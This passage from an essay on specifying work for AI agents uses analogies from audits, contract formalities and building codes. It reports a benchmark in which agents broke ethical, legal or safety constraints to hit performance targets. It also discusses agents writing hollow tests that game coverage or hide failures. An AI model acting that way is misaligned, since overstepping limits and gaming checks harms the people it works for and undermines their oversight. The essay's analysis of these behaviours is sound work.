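- Formative: having to produce the text makes someone do something valuable. Writing the essay teaches the student to construct an argument, and having to give reasons makes a judge deliberate.
- Constitutive: the process is part of what the thing is. The same words are a valid statute only if a legislature has passed them by the required procedure.

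An audit shows why a text may not be enough evidence on its own. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious error in their accounts, and a careful auditor finds 80% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 companies, 92 get a clean report, and 2 of those 92 (about 2.2%) have an error. If an agent writes the same clean report for every company without opening the accounts, 10% of the companies with clean reports have an error. A lender learns nothing from the agent's report, even if it matches the auditor's word for word and the company's accounts are in order.

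The specification for an audit therefore has to require the examination and some evidence that it took place. The same goes for peer review, where an editor wants to know that someone competent has looked for mistakes in the paper.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour note that AI can weaken such evidence just by being available. A tailored email from a student to a possible supervisor used to be a sign of interest because it took time to write. Now that anyone can generate one in seconds, the supervisor learns less from it, even if the student spent all evening writing it.

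Mathematicians are having a similar argument about proofs, now that AI systems can solve major open problems. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories fear that companies rushing to announce solutions will skip this process, and that students will lose the problems they learn from.

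Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, gives a good example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* of how someone can learn from a problem without solving it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but discovered that if you keep taking differences between successive nth powers, you eventually get a constant sequence. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which differ by 2 each time. When he met the topic later at school, he understood it much better because he had found it himself.

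Gowers nevertheless disagrees that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the other way round, and he thinks it has been good to have both. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. In the same piece, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters most, but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results when universities have spent decades rewarding people for the same thing.

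These objections seem right about some requests. An engineer who needs to know whether an encryption scheme has a certain property can rely on a computer-checked proof that nobody understands, but a professor who sets a problem to train a student can't accept one. The two proofs could be identical, so whether a proof succeeds depends on what the person who asked for it wanted.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper for its 2027 conference to have a video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee added this rule because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee worries about the number and quality of submissions, and about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

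STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video with an author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video and still evaluate mainly the paper, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. Such a rejection makes more sense if the conference is meant to help researchers learn from one another as well as to select the best theorems.

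The video is itself a form that an author could imitate by reading out an AI-written script. A recording also can't show whether the author can answer questions, which was the committee's worry. Live questioning would be better evidence but harder to organise for the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions the committee expected. The committee describes the new rules as experiments, and the conference isn't until June 2027.

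A replacement process may also preserve only part of what the original did. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour give the example of an oral exam, which restores the evidence of what a student knows but not the practice of writing and revising an argument. Sometimes the lost part doesn't matter. In 2011, while abroad, President Obama had an autopen sign a bill into law. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president has to make the decision personally but can delegate the signing.

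For many deliverables, the process has no value apart from the result. A test that compares the balance with 70 catches a wrong balance regardless of who wrote it or how little they learned. If the company wanted a new engineer to learn the payments module by writing its tests, that would be a reason to give the job to the engineer instead of an agent, since no extra requirement on the test file would teach the engineer anything.

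### Forms with functions of their own

The law often insists on a particular form, such as a signature or a written document, even when everyone knows what the parties wanted. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller set out the reasons in 1941, in an article called "Consideration and Form". Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, summarises three functions:

- Evidentiary: the form provides good evidence of what the parties agreed.
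- Cautionary: it makes people think carefully before they commit themselves.
- Channelling: it gives people a clear way to make a promise legally enforceable, so that they can plan around the difference between promises that are and promises that aren't.

A written contract for the sale of a house serves three purposes. If the parties later disagree about the price, a court can read the contract. Having to sign it gives a hasty buyer a moment to reconsider. It also lets both sides distinguish a binding sale from an informal conversation about one.

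Fuller explained channelling by comparing legal forms with language. In a passage in CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts casebook, Fuller writes that speakers have to force their meaning into "defined and recognizable channels". Such a form can also save the work of interpretation. *Two Forms of Formalism in Contract Law* gives the example of "as is", words that have a legal effect because of their form alone, so nobody has to investigate what the seller privately meant by them.

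The payments company can use forms for the same purposes. Its test runner treats a function as a test only if the name begins with `test_`, so if an agent named a test `verify_refund`, it would never run, however good it was. The prefix serves as a channel because it separates tests from other code without anyone reading them. Requiring an engineer to sign before deleting a failing test serves as a caution, and a dated log of test runs provides evidence if a customer later disputes a charge.

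Other forms matter because separately made parts have to fit together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated the effect by a factor of about 4.45. Either unit would have worked if both programs had used it, but the interface specification called for newton-seconds and the first program's team hadn't followed it. Someone who checked only that program's output might have found nothing wrong.

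These arguments support only forms that still serve their purpose. Fuller asked whether the circumstances of a promise already supplied the evidence, caution and clarity that a form was meant to provide. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, a requirement called consideration, though even a peppercorn can be enough. Kennedy reports that Fuller thought courts could drop consideration for written guarantees in business, where the situation already serves the same purposes.

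Insisting on form can also lead to wrongful rejections. Kennedy notes that a promise without the required form was void, however clear the promisor's intentions were. The equivalent for a deliverable is rejecting work that serves its function because it lacks the specified form. Legal formalities allow some wrongful rejections in exchange for certainty.

A form can outlive its function too. The CALI chapter quotes the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg on the history of the seal, which once involved hot wax and an object that personified its owner. The ritual made people deliberate and left good evidence. Later, a printed device or the letters "L.S." replaced the wax, and few people who signed a contract noticed or understood them.

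The same chapter includes *In re Greene*, a 1930 case. A married man had promised his former lover $1,000 a month, among other things, in a sealed document that mentioned a payment of $1 in return. He later went bankrupt, and she claimed $375,700 from his estate. The judge rejected the whole claim for lack of consideration. He said the seal would have decided the case in her favour a hundred years earlier, but in New York it now created only a presumption of consideration, which the other side could rebut.

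The company's 90% coverage requirement may have declined similarly. When programmers wrote every test by hand, they had usually thought at least briefly about each line of code the tests ran. An agent can reach 90% without thinking about refunds at all, so the number is much weaker evidence than it was. One way to find requirements like this is to ask which person or program would have trouble if the agent ignored them. Ignoring the `test_` prefix would cause trouble for the test runner. Ignoring the function name `get_annotation`, which a SWE-bench Verified problem required but didn't mention, seems to cause trouble only for the benchmark's own tests.

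### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A functional requirement is of little use if nobody can check it until the damage is done. New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced a mixture of local rules, many of which prescribed materials and methods, with a national code that described results. Roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Structural parts generally had to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow a published method, called an "acceptable solution", which automatically counted as meeting the code, or propose another design and show that it would work.

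Over the next decade or so, builders put up tens of thousands of homes that let in water. Many had plaster-style cladding, small eaves or none, and no drainage gap behind the cladding. Water entered around windows and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the wooden frames. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, though the number could have been anywhere from 22,000 to 89,000. It put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

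An inspector who sees a house only a few times over a few months can't confirm that "the walls keep out water and the frame lasts 50 years", even though that describes very well what a homeowner wants. Whatever results the code required, in practice houses were judged by someone's opinion of a drawing and an unfinished wall. By the time a frame rotted, the company that built it might no longer exist. The political scientist Peter May argued in 2003 that the reform had loosened control over methods without making builders, inspectors and regulators sufficiently accountable for results.

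Whether the performance-based code was the main cause is disputed. Part of the problem came from the prescriptive side of the system. In the 1990s, a revised standard allowed untreated pine in wall frames, and that standard later became part of an acceptable solution. Untreated pine rots quickly when it stays wet, so a builder who followed the published method exactly could still make the damage worse. In 2002, an official inquiry led by Don Hunn found failings throughout the industry, from design and workmanship to inspection, rather than a single cause.

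The Vancouver region had a "leaky condo" crisis in the 1980s and 1990s under a much more prescriptive code than New Zealand's. The buildings had some of the same features, including face-sealed walls that couldn't drain. This kind of failure can therefore happen without performance-based rules, and one country's experience can't show how much those rules contributed. New Zealand's experience does show that stating the right function didn't protect people when nobody could verify it in time.

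The government kept the performance-based code but tightened the acceptable solutions, the building methods that automatically comply with it. From 2004, these again required treated timber in most wall frames. New guidance on walls included a risk score for each design, based on features that make leaks more likely, such as narrow eaves and exposure to wind, and required a drained gap behind the cladding of riskier houses. Inspectors can check for the gap and the treated timber more easily than they can judge whether a wall will last 50 years.

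Prescribing a method in this way means relying on evidence from older houses instead of checking the new one. This works only if the evidence is good and the new case is similar to the old ones. The untreated pine and the faulty equation in the standard for the Robin Rigg foundations were both bad prescriptions. It is therefore sensible to allow other designs, provided that whoever proposes one has to supply the evidence for it.

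The payments company has the same difficulty with late retries, because it can't wait a year to find out whether its tests would have prevented double charges. It could require every retry test to use the company's simulated provider, which deletes keys after 24 hours as the real one does. This rule dictates a method, but an engineer can check that the tests follow it the day they arrive. The company would have to drop or change the rule if the provider changed its policy.

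### Limits on means

An agent told only what result to achieve may achieve it in a way the requester would not have allowed. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs. Each job tied the agent's success to a performance figure, which the agent could improve by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. One version of each job ordered the agent to produce the result, and another only pressured it to do well.

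The agents' violation rates ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and nine of the 12 models had rates between 30% and 50%. The models often recognised such actions as unethical when later asked to assess them separately, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the violations.

Li and colleagues designed the jobs to tempt the agents, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The models also date from late 2025, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that at least some newer models stay within their permissions much more reliably. Still, the rates differed strikingly between models, so a requester who gives only a target is relying heavily on which model receives it.

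The benchmark also does not show that an explicit limit would have helped. In Matter's experiments with missing software packages, a rule against inventing replacements often failed on its own. It worked best alongside a clear way to stop and report the problem, perhaps because an agent that is allowed neither to cheat nor to fail has no acceptable option.

A list of forbidden methods has two further weaknesses. Nobody can think of every bad method in advance, and a broad prohibition may exclude a good one. If the company forbids any change to the payments module, for example, the agent can't make a harmless two-line change that would let the tests control the clock. The agent could ask for permission, but that only helps if somebody is available to answer.

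Where possible, the company should enforce the limits through the working environment, for example by giving the agent read-only access to the module and fake card numbers. Those measures work whether or not the agent reads the instructions. Written limits are most useful for what the environment can't prevent, such as writing a test that hides its own failures.

Limits also matter more when the company delegates a broader function, because the agent then has more harmful ways to achieve it.

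### A mixed specification for the payments tests

Instead of asking for "50 passing tests with 90% coverage", the company can now describe the function it needs and add only the form and process requirements it can justify. The numbers below are invented, as before.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Function | The tests fail when a change makes the module charge or refund the wrong amount, or charge twice for one purchase. They pass when a change does none of these things. |
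| Users | The engineers who change the module, and the release manager, who reads the results but doesn't write code. |
| Conditions of use | The tests run after every change, with no connection to the real provider. A failure stops the release. |
| Acceptance tests | After delivery, we will run the tests on 40 faulty versions of the module and 10 harmless changes that you have not seen. The tests must catch at least 36 of the faults, including every double charge, and raise at most one false alarm. An engineer who has not seen the tests must be able to tell from a failure what went wrong. |
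| Limits on means | Do not change the module, the existing tests or the test runner's settings. Do not use real card details. Do not write tests that hide their own failures. |
| If you cannot achieve the function | Deliver the tests that work, and list the behaviour they do not cover and the reason. If a correct test fails because the module has a bug, leave it failing and describe the bug. |

The requirements of form go in a separate list, where each has to come with a reason.

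| Formal requirement | Reason | When the company should drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Test names begin with `test_` | The test runner ignores everything else | If it changes to a runner that finds tests another way |
| Each name says which behaviour the test checks | The release manager sees only the names of failed tests | If the results page starts to show a full explanation |
| Tests of retries use the company's simulated provider | It deletes keys after 24 hours, as the real one does | If the provider changes its policy and nobody has updated the simulation |
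| The whole suite runs in under five minutes | Engineers skip slower suites when they are in a hurry | If the tests move to a machine that runs them automatically |

The specification no longer sets a number of tests because nobody could give a reason for one. The agent can still report coverage for information, but it no longer has to reach 90%, so 20 well-chosen tests could be enough.

The hollow suite and the comparison with a saved copy of the module would both fail these acceptance tests. The genuine suite would also fail at first if the seeded faults included late retries, which it doesn't test and which can charge a customer twice. The company would ask for those tests to be added, already knowing that the rest of the suite was worth keeping.

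Some of the requirements may conflict. If thorough tests of late retries take the suite to six minutes, the agent needs to know whether to drop the tests or exceed the limit. The company could say that the limits on means always hold, and that function otherwise takes priority over form. Someone can later fix a suite that runs a minute too long, but the company can't take back a customer's card number once the agent has copied it into a file that every engineer can read.

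The last row of the first table matters most when part of the job turns out to be impossible. Suppose the simulated provider is broken and never deletes keys. The agent can't change it, and a test of a late retry would pass even if the module were wrong. The original request gave the agent good reason to include that test, because it would pass and add to the count. Under the new request, the agent should leave the test out and tell the company that nothing yet protects customers from a second charge after 24 hours.
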